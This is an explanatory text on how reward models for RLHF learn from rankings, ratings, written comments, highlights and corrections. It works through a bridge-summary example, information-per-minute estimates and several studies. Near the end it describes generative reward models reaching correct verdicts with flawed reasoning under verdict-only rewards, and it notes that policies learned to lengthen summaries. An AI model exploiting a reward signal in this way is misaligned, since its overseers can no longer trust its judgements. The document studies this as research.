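# Natural language, rankings, highlighting and corrections as feedback for training reward models

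## What a reward model learns from, and four ways to give it feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula but most people can recognise, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply. A *reward model* first learns from the judgements to score any output by how good people would find it. Those scores then guide the training of a second model, the *policy*, which is the one people eventually use. People can express a judgement by picking the better of two outputs, writing a comment, marking the part they object to, or correcting it. Each of these is a *feedback channel*, and whoever builds a reward model has to choose one or combine several.

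The modern version of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and said which clip was better. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. ChatGPT later made the method famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now just one stage in training a language model, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It mostly teaches style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Language models now supply many of the judgements too, though Lambert finds that they have not fully replaced people.

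### The three steps

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early project on summaries of Reddit posts that shows what each step involves.

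For the first step, the team sampled several summaries of each post, some from the policy itself and some from other sources. Hired labelers then compared the summaries in pairs and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The second step began with a language model that could already write summaries. The team added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained this reward model to give a higher number to the summary the labeler had picked. In the third step, the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Each summary received one score, given only at its end, so the score didn't show which sentences had raised or lowered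 it. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models trained this way often end up producing nonsense.

Training on labelers' choices between summaries worked well for its time. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation. But the policies also learned to write longer summaries, and for the larger policy in the study, length accounted for about a third of the advantage over imitation. Perhaps the labelers did want longer summaries, but we can't tell from their choices alone, which is a large part of why people consider other kinds of feedback.

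### A summary with three faults

Suppose a policy has written this 100-word summary of an article in a local newspaper:

> Engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge in Norwood last autumn and found cracks in two of its six supports. About 9,000 cars cross it on a normal weekday, and the nearest other crossing is three miles upstream. Residents filled a public meeting on 14 May to ask about school buses and ambulances. The local government will try to provide other transport for people affected. Shop owners on the east bank said they feared losing customers, and the mayor promised them lower rates for a year. The council voted to close the bridge to all traffic for eighteen months from July.

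Summary A gives the wrong date for the meeting, which took place on 4 May according to the article. Its fourth sentence is far too formal for a local paper, and the main news, that the bridge will close, comes last. Summary B, of the same article, opens with the closure, has the right date and keeps a plain tone, but it is shorter and leaves out the shop owners. One reader might give the following feedback through each channel.

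| Channel | What the reader gives |
|---|---|
| Ranking | B is better than A. |
| Comment | "The meeting was on 4 May. One sentence sounds like a legal notice, and the closure should come first." |
| Highlight | Marks for "bad" on "14 May" and on the sentence that begins "The municipality shall". |
| Correction | A new version of A, with the last sentence moved to the top, "14 May" changed to "4 May", and the fourth sentence changed to "The city will try to arrange other transport for people who need it." |

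A *ranking* puts outputs in order of quality. With only two outputs, it is called a *pairwise comparison*. A *comment*, or critique, is free text about what is good or bad in an output. A *highlight* marks the part of the output that a judgement applies to. A *correction* is an edited version of the output that improves on the original.

### From a choice to a score

Most reward models learn from the first row of that table, through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to summary A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

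P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its scores make people's actual choices probable. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice.

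Suppose that early in training, the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning and B 27%, since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72. The reader picks B. The loss is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. If the two scores are later swapped, B has the 73% chance and the loss falls to 0.31. The push on each score equals one minus the probability the model gave the reader's choice, so it shrinks toward zero as that probability rises.

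The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a score has meaning only relative to another score. Longer rankings can also be used, because a ranking of four summaries contains six pairs. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that people called incomparable. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired labeler can pick the wrong clip even when the difference is obvious, and the formula alone gives such mistakes almost no probability.

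The formula gives each output one score, which forces all preferences into a single consistent order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction as the reason for methods that replace the single score with a game between outputs. The scores also combine the preferences of everyone who took part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the result is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on whom the builders sampled and how they combined the answers.

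A choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1 to the person judging. Another is worth 10, but the person notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth 0. The second averages 4 but loses six comparisons out of ten, so a reward model that fits those comparisons will score it lower. Some interfaces have labelers rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that builders commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training.

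### Comments, highlights and corrections

For the bridge summary, "B is better" doesn't specify why. The reason could be the date, the tone, the order, or any combination of them, which makes seven possible explanations, and B's shorter length adds more. Comparisons across many summaries can separate these explanations, as long as the faults don't always occur together. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to credit the wrong feature, because each label carries so little information.

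The comment in the table covers all three faults and supplies the right date. It is less precise about location, since "one sentence" could be any of the six. A person would find the right one at once, but software has to work it out. The bigger difficulty is that the Bradley-Terry formula takes a choice as input, not a paragraph, so somebody has to decide what the comment implies about the scores.

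Highlighting does nearly the opposite. It shows exactly where the date and the stiff sentence are, but not what is wrong with them. A mark on "14 May" could mean that the date is wrong or that the summary should leave out dates. The third fault has no good place to mark. The closure sentence is the most important one in the six-sentence summary, and its wording is fine, but it comes too late. A reader who marks it as bad for that reason may teach the reward model to penalise a sentence that a good summary needs.

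A highlight also needs a judgement with it. Kaufmann and colleagues class marks that show only which parts matter as supplementary feedback, which cannot train a reward model alone. Professional translators add the judgement by labelling each mark. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, prints the faulty translation "The worst food in the world are Portuguese" and labels "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. Each labelled mark shows where the error is, what kind it is and how serious it is, which makes it close to a very short comment.

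The correction fixes everything, and it fits the formula fairly easily. Casper and colleagues describe training the reward model to prefer the corrected version to the original. These two versions differ in far fewer ways than A and B do. Both mention the shop owners and the cracked supports, so those details cannot explain the preference. But the three changes are made together, so the edited text doesn't show whether the reader cared more about the date or the tone, or would have accepted the old order if the rest had been right.

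### Form, content and granularity

Feedback has three properties that can vary separately, though discussions often conflate them. *Form* is the channel a person uses to give the feedback. *Content* is what the person claims, for instance that the date is wrong. *Granularity* is the size of the unit the claim applies to, from a single word to the whole output.

The same feedback can take any of the four forms. A reader who notices a wrong date in a summary can write "wrong date", highlight the date as a factual error, correct it, or rank the summary below a copy that differs only in the date. Each form can also be used at several granularities. "Reads badly" is a comment on the whole summary, while "too stiff" may be a comment on one sentence, and a ranking can compare two complete summaries or two versions of a single sentence. Kaufmann and colleagues treat granularity as a separate attribute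 and list both comparisons and natural language as compatible with any value of it. If comments on single sentences work better than rankings of whole summaries in an experiment, the reason may therefore be the use of natural language or the smaller unit.

General written rules differ from feedback on a particular answer. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for answers to a given prompt. In an example that Lambert reprints, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and the first of ten criteria requires exactly five. Language models then grade answers against the list, and Lambert reports gains from training on such grades in areas like scientific reasoning and factuality. For the bridge article, a rubric might include "The first sentence states the council's decision." Someone could write that rule before any summary existed, and it would apply to all of them. The comment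 "the closure should come first" is about summary A. Turning it into the rule requires guessing whether the reader also meant it for other articles, such as every report of a council vote or a feature on the bridge's history, and the reader may never have thought about that. When a language model applies the rubric to summary A, the grade is the model's judgement of A, and the person who wrote the rubric may never have seen that summary.

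### Richness against efficiency

Casper and colleagues claim that RLHF faces a trade-off between the richness and efficiency of feedback. They consider this a fundamental limit, which improvements within RLHF cannot fully remove. Comparisons are the most common type of feedback, but they don't precisely measure how strong a preference is. Corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the skill of the person making them. Language can convey a lot at once, but people speak imprecisely and use language differently across cultures, which makes it hard to capture what they mean in a reward model. *Bridging the Gap* similarly says that, for text generation, simpler feedback formats are often easier to collect and use but contain less information.

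Some of this is now out of date. In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied the existing techniques for inferring rewards from language to large language models. Since then, *generative reward models*, language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, have become common, and they at least offer an obvious way to use written comments. The trade-off looks harder to escape, since carefully editing the bridge summary will always take more work than clicking on B.

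The same authors wrote that it was unclear which type of feedback, or which combination, is best for learning what people want. Kaufmann and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task, the person and the system being trained, and may change during training. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book still lists the type of feedback as an open question, including whether pairwise choices capture preferences in the intended form and how they would compare with more detailed feedback on the same data. To choose a type of feedback, someone has to estimate how far the comment on summary A narrows down what the reader wants, compared with a bare "B is better", and how many bare choices the same money would have bought.

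## Estimating what each judgement tells the model and what it costs

Comparing a written comment with a click requires a measure that applies to both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide the basis for one by treating all feedback as a choice. The person could have done several things and picked one that leads to a good result by their own standards. If r is the reward function that describes those standards, the probability that the person chooses option c is

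P(c | r) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / (the sum of the same expression over all the options)

The *grounding function* ψ maps each option to the output or outputs it stands for, and E averages the reward over those outputs. The *rationality coefficient* β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. In the earlier example, summary A scored 2 and summary B scored 1. With β = 1, the person has a 73% chance of picking A, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the special case with two options. With β = 3 the chance rises to 95%, and with β = 0 the person picks at random. Builders usually have to guess β, and a bad guess distorts what the model learns.

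The learner uses this formula in reverse, to infer the reward function from the person's choice. It assigns more probability to reward functions that made the choice likely, and the size of the change depends on what else the person could have chosen.

| Channel | Options the person had | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two summaries | The summary picked |
| Ranking of four | 24 possible orders | A pick of the best of four, then of the best of the remaining three, and so on |
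| Highlight | Every span the reader could have marked | The span marked |
| Correction | Every edit the reader could have made | The edited summary |
| Comment | Everything the reader could have written | All summaries that fit the comment |

In a comparison, the options are on the screen, but in the last three rows the learner has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. If the only options for a correction were the original and the edited version, the correction shows that the edited version is better. If the options were all possible edits, it shows that this edit is close to the best one possible. This much stronger conclusion may be false, since the reader may have made three changes and stopped because they were tired.

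Free text is harder still. Someone instructing a robot that accepts twenty instructions chooses from those twenty, but someone commenting on summary A chooses from every remark that might have occurred to them, and the remarks they didn't make affect the meaning of the one they did. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey it, but a person who wanted that would have said "stay still". The robot can infer this only if "stay still" is among the options it considers. The comment on summary A doesn't mention the sentence about the cracked supports. That silence means the sentence is fine if the reader would have pointed out any fault, but it means very little if they wrote down only the first three things they noticed.

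### Upper bounds in bits

Information theory measures the information in a message by how much uncertainty the message removes. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers provides one *bit*, and a choice among N options provides at most log₂ N bits.

A comparison between two summaries carries at most 1 bit. If the person picks the better summary only 75% of the time, their answer leaves −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits, of uncertainty about which is better. The answer therefore carries only about 0.19 bits, and five such answers together carry less information than one fully reliable answer.

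A ranking of four summaries carries up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. This is less than the 6 bits of six separate comparisons, because some of the six answers follow from the others. In a text of 100 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads), a highlight can start at any token and end at that token or any later one, which makes 5,050 possible spans. One highlight therefore carries up to log₂ 5050, or about 12.3 bits. The comment on summary A has 19 words. If the reader chose each word from a vocabulary of 1,000, the comment could carry up to about 190 bits.

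By this count, the comment is worth a thousand comparisons at 75% accuracy, which is absurd. The bounds are this high because they include every different message a person could send, and many differences between messages have nothing to do with the reward. For example, one reader might mark "14 May" and another "on 14 May" and mean the same thing.

The three faults in summary A give seven combinations that could explain the reader's preference for B. If these are equally likely and nothing else is in doubt, the total uncertainty is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and no message can remove more than that, however long it is. The comment names all three faults, which removes all 2.8 bits. The highlights cover the date and the stiff sentence but leave open whether the order mattered, so two explanations remain and the highlights have removed 1.8 bits. "B is better" removes nothing, because all seven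 explanations predict it.

A better pair would make the comparison more useful. Suppose the reader compares A with a copy that differs only in the date, and may call a tie. Four of the seven explanations include the date and imply that the reader will prefer the copy, while the other three imply a tie. The answer then carries almost one bit. An answer carries less information when the model can already predict it. If the model predicts an answer with justified 95% confidence, the answer carries at most 0.29 bits.

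The useful quantity is therefore the *expected information gain*, or how much an answer will reduce uncertainty about the reward on average. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for whichever type of feedback has the highest expected gain, and note that the calculation can also account for the human time required. They tested the idea with simulated people in simple navigation tasks, choosing between comparisons and demonstrations, in which the person performs the task. Demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining what it had learned, which suggests that the best type of feedback can change during a project. But the simulated people made no mistakes, and the experiment counted questions rather than minutes, so it doesn't show which type would take less human time in practice.

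### Rankings and ratings

A *rating* gives a single output a number or grade, such as 5 out of 7. Ratings are the main alternative to rankings for getting quick feedback, and each makes up for a weakness of the other.

According to Casper and colleagues, comparing two outputs takes less mental effort than rating them, and people often don't know how to express quality as a number. Ratings also vary more between people, and the order in which outputs appear affects them. They can also shift as the policy improves. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A summary that gets a 6 early in training might therefore get a 4 later, when the reader expects more.

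A rating adds information about intensity. In the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, comparisons favoured the action with the lower average value. Ratings would average 1 for that action and 4 for the other, which puts them in the right order. This works only if a given number means roughly the same thing each time.

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, points out that people have to break ties arbitrarily when they compare two outputs of similar quality, and that rating scales are noisy at the boundaries between grades.

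The best-known evidence that ratings and pairwise choices conflict comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). The researchers had people rate a language model's responses from 1 to 7 and separately choose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" allowed. They then converted the ratings to choices, so that a 5 beats a 4. Across 500 pairs, the two formats agreed only 41% of the time. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs, its ratings and choices agreed 42% of the time.

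Most of the roughly 60% disagreement between ratings and rankings involves ties. In 45% of the human cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in 14% of cases, which is about a third of the cases where both picked a winner. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others within a single format, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between ratings and rankings, scored the same way, is about 63%. The formats therefore disagree about as much as people using the same format do, and much of the disagreement may be noise. The pairs on which the formats disagreed were also closer in quality.

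Some of the disagreement between rankings and ratings does seem to come from the format. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the dense one down. Bansal and colleagues later trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings and another on its ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the rankings version won 45% of the time and the ratings version 39%, against 34% without a reward model. When people rated the responses instead, the two versions were nearly level. Tests of rankings against ratings should therefore judge the results in both formats.

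A newer experiment contrasts comparisons with ratings more cleanly because the same people judged the same items both ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts, five for each of three categories, to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (1 when everyone produces the same order, 0 when there is no agreement), was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the team equalised the numbers.

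Ratings were still useful for setting the scale. Zhao and colleagues used two methods to turn the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores differed by 0.28 points on average, and by only 0.16 when the fixed points were paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. A reward model needs such a scale if it has to decide whether an output is good enough to publish, but not if it only has to pick the better of two.

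Noisy ratings can also be good enough to train on. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated attempts by simulated robots and often gave different ratings to attempts that the task's own reward scored about the same. Policies trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on consistent, computer-generated ones. When raters disagree with a benchmark, the raters may sometimes be right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between human ratings of robot clips and benchmark scores. For humanoid robots, the benchmark gave high scores for upright, forward movement that the raters did not consider walking.

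### Measured times and agreement

A comparison often takes less time than a rating, but the saving can shrink or disappear. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. But each comparison gives less information about a painting's overall level, so a project may need more of them. For 1,000 paintings, the study estimates 38 hours for five ratings each and 30 hours for the ten comparisons each that give comparable performance, which reduces the time saving from 61% per judgement to 21% overall. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference between the time its eight participants took to compare and to rate. Rating a caption took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading.

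Reading time also affects how much extra time richer feedback takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to judge pairs of long answers about a document. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. Comparing the answers, highlighting what they liked and disliked in both, and ticking reasons for each highlight took 455 seconds, only 9% more, because most of the work was reading.

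Comments can take far longer. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional annotators over 4,200 comparisons of chatbot replies. The annotators took 56 to 57 seconds on average to make a comparison, and another 275 to 309 seconds to explain it aloud while watching a replay of their actions on the screen. This is probably near the upper end for comments, since they had to describe how they understood the conversation, evaluated each reply and reached their decision. Feedback from professional translators falls somewhere in between. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, estimate that comparing two translations costs about a third less than marking and classifying the errors. None of these studies timed corrections.

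Agreement on comparisons varies widely. In *ActReview* (2026), two graduate-level annotators with experience of peer review gave the same answer in 93% of their judgements of machine-written reviews. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on their long answers, with a Fleiss κ of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues' translators reached only 0.24 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's α, but many of their choices were hard because the study deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. These differences probably have more to do with the material than with the annotators' skill.

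How often annotators agree gives a rough idea of their accuracy. If two people each pick the better output with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Casper and colleagues list agreement rates of 63% to 77% from earlier language-model projects. By this formula, those rates correspond to an accuracy of about 75% to 87%, so each comparison gives 0.19 to 0.43 bits of information. The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, so differences in taste count as mistakes.

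### Information per minute

These figures allow a rough calculation for chatbot replies. In the helpfulness judgements that He and colleagues timed, a comparison took 57 seconds and a spoken comment added 276. Highlighting added 36 seconds in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, although their texts were longer. A comparison carries 0.19 bits. The calculation also assumes, as guesses, that highlights add 1 bit about the reward and that a comment adds 2 bits after allowing for misunderstandings.

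| Feedback | Time | Information | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 57 s | 0.19 bits | 0.20 |
| Comparison and highlights | 93 s | 1.19 bits | 0.77 |
| Comparison and spoken comment | 333 s | 2.19 bits | 0.39 |

Highlights give the most information per minute and plain comparisons the least, but small changes in the assumptions can alter the order. If annotators are right 87% of the time instead of 75%, a comparison carries 0.43 bits. Plain comparisons then give 0.45 bits per minute, slightly more than comments at 0.44 but still less than highlights at 0.92.

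The time a comment takes matters even more. With the original accuracy, comments give more bits per minute than highlights if they take less than about 114 seconds. The 19-word comment on summary A might take 30 seconds to type, which would give 1.5 bits per minute, almost twice the rate for highlights. The same limit applies to a correction that adds 2 bits.

The order depends most on the two guesses. Highlights need to add only 0.12 bits to beat plain comparisons, but a spoken comment has to add about 0.9 bits, because the annotator could have made almost five more comparisons in the same time. An experiment by He and colleagues comes close to testing whether explanations are worth the time. They showed language models some of an annotator's past choices, with or without the spoken explanations, and had the models predict that annotator's other choices. Adding explanations raised average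 accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% for judgements of helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness, but they don't report either gain as statistically significant. Showing four past choices instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 points for helpfulness, slightly less than explanations did, and by 5.6 points for harmlessness, clearly more than explanations did. The models were imitating individual annotators from a handful of examples, so the benefit to a reward model trained on thousands of comments could be larger or smaller.

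## Turning written comments into training data for a reward model

The reader's comment on summary A was "The meeting was on 4 May. One sentence sounds like a legal notice, and the closure should come first." The Bradley-Terry formula can't use this comment until someone converts it into numbers, comparisons or grades. Each method keeps a different part of the comment.

### Splitting a comment into sentiment and features

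One method treats a comment as an opinion about particular *features*, properties that a program can represent as numbers, such as 1 for a summary with a wrong date and 0 for one without. The program identifies which features the comment is about and gives the comment a *sentiment*, a number for how positive or negative it is. Regression then finds the feature weights that best explain the sentiments. If a reader repeatedly criticizes formal wording, formal wording gets a negative weight. The score of a new summary is the sum of the weights of its features.

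*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. The hard part is finding the features, because people often don't name them. The paper distinguishes three types of remark. An *evaluative* remark, such as "Good job", concerns everything the learner just did, so the program links it to all the features of that behaviour. The program links an *imperative* remark, such as "You should have gone to the living room", to the features of the action it asks for. A *descriptive* remark, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", names its feature directly. The comment on summary A mixes two of these types.

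| Remark | Type | Features it concerns | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting was on 4 May" | Descriptive | The date | None in the words themselves |
| "One sentence sounds like a legal notice" | Descriptive | Formal wording | Negative, but only by implication |
| "The closure should come first" | Imperative | Those of a summary that opens with the closure | Positive towards that summary |

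A specific remark narrows the regression's estimates much more than a vague one. Suppose the regression has three features (a wrong date, legal wording and late news) and starts, as in Sumers and colleagues' work, with a best guess of 0 for each weight and a standard deviation of 5. A reader writes "legal wording is bad", with a sentiment of −10. The best guess for legal wording becomes −9.8, and its standard deviation falls to 0.7. If the reader writes "bad summary" instead, with the same sentiment, the best guesses for all three weights become −9.4, but their standard deviations fall only to 4.1. The vague remark gives a precise estimate of the average of the three weights but not of each one, so the date might still account for nearly all of the reader's annoyance.

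Measuring sentiment can also introduce errors. "The meeting was on 4 May" is a serious complaint, but it contains no negative word. Sumers and colleagues used a rule-based sentiment tool designed for social media posts, which would probably rate this remark as neutral. A regression fitted directly to that rating would assign the date a weight of 0 with high confidence, meaning that dates don't matter. The same tool may also count "like" in "sounds like a legal notice" as approval.

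To deal with such cases, the team built a second, *pragmatic* version with two extra rules. It treats a neutral remark as positive, because someone who says "pink circles" usually means that pink circles are good. It also lowers the weight of every feature the person did not mention, assuming that people mention what matters. The second rule suits a game with three colours and three shapes, but in the bridge example it would train the reward model to penalise summaries that mention the cracked supports, because the reader's comment leaves them out.

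In the game, a learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher who could see what each shape was worth sent messages after every round. The team first recorded 104 pairs of people playing, then recruited 148 new people to teach three artificial learners. The literal version scored 34.7% of the maximum and the pragmatic version 42.8%. A neural network that learned to predict the rewards directly from earlier messages scored 35.0%. Human learners reached 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores.

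The pragmatic version nearly matched people, but the game was an easy test. Teachers referred to colours and shapes in predictable words, so a list of synonyms was enough to find the features. Nobody has such a list for newspaper summaries. A language model can now do part of this work by labelling which states or parts of an output the commenter praises or blames, but someone still has to decide which features the regression should track.

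Teachers also tended to give the less useful types of remark. Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of the recorded rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. The pragmatic version scored 58.2% when trained only on descriptive remarks, 50.4% when trained only on evaluative ones and 31.7% when trained only on imperative ones. Asking annotators to name the property they object to could therefore make their comments much more useful for training a reward model.

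*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains when people do this without being asked. It compares instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which give the value of a feature. The instruction "Move the closure to the top" fixes summary A, but a model has to infer the reason behind it to apply it to another article. The description "Readers want the decision first" applies to any report of a council vote.

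Participants in the study advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick. When a tourist would visit only the patch on the screen, most participants gave an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom. When the tourist would go on to patches that the participant couldn't see, most gave a description, such as that spots are good. This matched the mathematical model, in which instructions yield more reward for a single choice and descriptions yield more as the number of unseen choices grows. A reward model is like a tourist who will visit many unseen patches, because it will score outputs that no annotator has read.

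The same study also used the type of remark, instruction or description, as information. One program inferred from it how far ahead the speaker was thinking, and generalised cautiously from instructions and broadly from descriptions. Its later choices earned 0.94 points on average, compared with 0.79 for a program that took every remark literally. However, the 99 participants picked their 2,772 remarks from drop-down menus, so the result concerns what people choose to convey. With free text, a program would also have to work out what the remarks mean.

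### Treating a comment as a direction

Some comments only make sense relative to the output they are about. For example, "less formal" gives a direction of change but not the right level of formality. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such comments to train reward models for robots.

They first build a shared map of robot behaviour and comments. One neural network turns each *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, into a point. A language model turns each comment into an arrow on the same map. Each training example consists of two trajectories and a sentence that describes how they differ, such as "move faster" if the robot is faster in the second. The sentence expresses no preference, and a person might well like the slower trajectory. Training adjusts the points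 and arrows until the arrow for "move faster" runs from slow trajectories to fast ones. On new examples in two simulated environments, the arrow pointed the right way 83% to 85% of the time.

A person then watches one trajectory and comments on it. The program adds the comment's arrow to the trajectory's point, and the new point represents an imaginary, improved trajectory. The program can then use the Bradley-Terry formula as usual, with the imaginary trajectory as the winner and the real one as the loser.

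The program gets a second kind of comparison from the same comment. The person could have asked for other changes but chose this one, so the program assumes that they prefer its result to the results of the other comments. This reasoning comes from Jeon and colleagues, who interpret a choice based on the alternatives that were available.

Suppose we apply the same method to summaries, using a map with one axis for plain wording and another for how early the main news comes. The reward model currently adds 0.5 to a summary's score for each step towards plain wording and 1 for each step towards earlier news. A reader of summary A writes "less formal", which moves it one step towards plain wording. The score rises by 0.5, so the formula gives a 62% chance that the reader prefers the new version to A. That agrees with the comment, so this comparison changes the reward model little. But a step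 towards earlier news would have raised the score by 1, so the formula gives only a 38% chance that the reader prefers the plainer version to the one with earlier news. Because the reader asked for plainer wording instead of earlier news, training raises the value of plain wording relative to early news.

That last step is valid only if people mention the most important change first or mention only that change. The comment on summary A follows the order of the text, from the date in the third sentence to the closure in the last, so its order doesn't indicate which change matters most.

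The date is a problem for this method because "4 May" doesn't give a direction in which to change the summary, as "less formal" does. Hirota and colleagues designed the method for comments about one predefined feature at a time and suggest that a language model could break longer comments into parts. They also note that real comments, such as "Be careful around that stove", are often not comparisons. Even a comparison doesn't specify how large the change should be. After many comments of "less formal", a simple reward model will keep giving higher scores to less formal text until other readers start to write "too casual".

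Ten people tested the method against plain comparisons by training a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook in a toy kitchen without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons in separate sessions; half started with comments and half with comparisons. In a survey afterwards, they rated the version trained on comments 23.9% higher on average. During the sessions, they also gave significantly higher ratings (in the statistical sense) to the trajectories that the reward model scored highest.

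Commenting took 11.3% less time than comparing, even though people had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten participants found comments time-efficient, and only one said so of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found comments convenient. He and colleagues timed annotators explaining a comparison they had already made, so the explanation could only add time, whereas here the comment replaced the comparison. The time advantage should be largest for videos and long documents, which take longer to go through than a comment takes to write.

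The 11.3% does not include the data Hirota and colleagues needed to build the map, which was 321 trajectories and 496 sentences about the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The test comments were about the same kitchen. Applying this to readers' comments on news summaries would first require collecting many pairs of summaries with descriptions of how they differ, and a complaint about something those descriptions didn't cover would produce an unreliable arrow.

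### Rewarding a reward model for the right reasons

Generative reward models write a critique before their verdict. Because they work in words, they don't need a list of features or a map. Developers usually train such a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same pair of responses, each with a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the human choice and 0 otherwise.

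This rewards lucky guesses. A model that chooses between summaries A and B at random will be right half the time. If it correctly chooses B but writes "B is better because it is shorter", it gets the same reward as it would for pointing out the wrong date. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer to a mathematics problem, but it easily can when there are only two possible verdicts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models gave a flawed critique with a correct verdict. They counted a critique as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it didn't match the human one closely enough. This was true for 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a small specialised reward model. In one example, a model correctly prefers the first of two answers about the French Revolution,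 but it cites the answer's structure and calls both factually correct, while the human critique points out historical errors in the second. The figures probably include some sound critiques that gave a different good reason from the human one.

Their remedy is to reward the model for agreeing with a person's reasons as well as the verdict:

- 0 for a wrong verdict, whatever the critique
- 1 + λ × *agreement* for a right verdict

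Agreement is 1 if the model's critique matches the human critique well enough and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. Output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. If λ is 0.5, a model gets 1.5 for preferring B and naming the right faults in A, 1 for preferring B because of its length, and 0 for preferring A.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, checks whether the model's critique matches the person's. It lists the decisive arguments in each and counts those that appear in both. *Precision* is the share of arguments in the model's critique that are also in the person's, and *recall* is the share of arguments in the person's critique that are also in the model's. The F1 score combines the two, and agreement is 1 if F1 is above 0.5.

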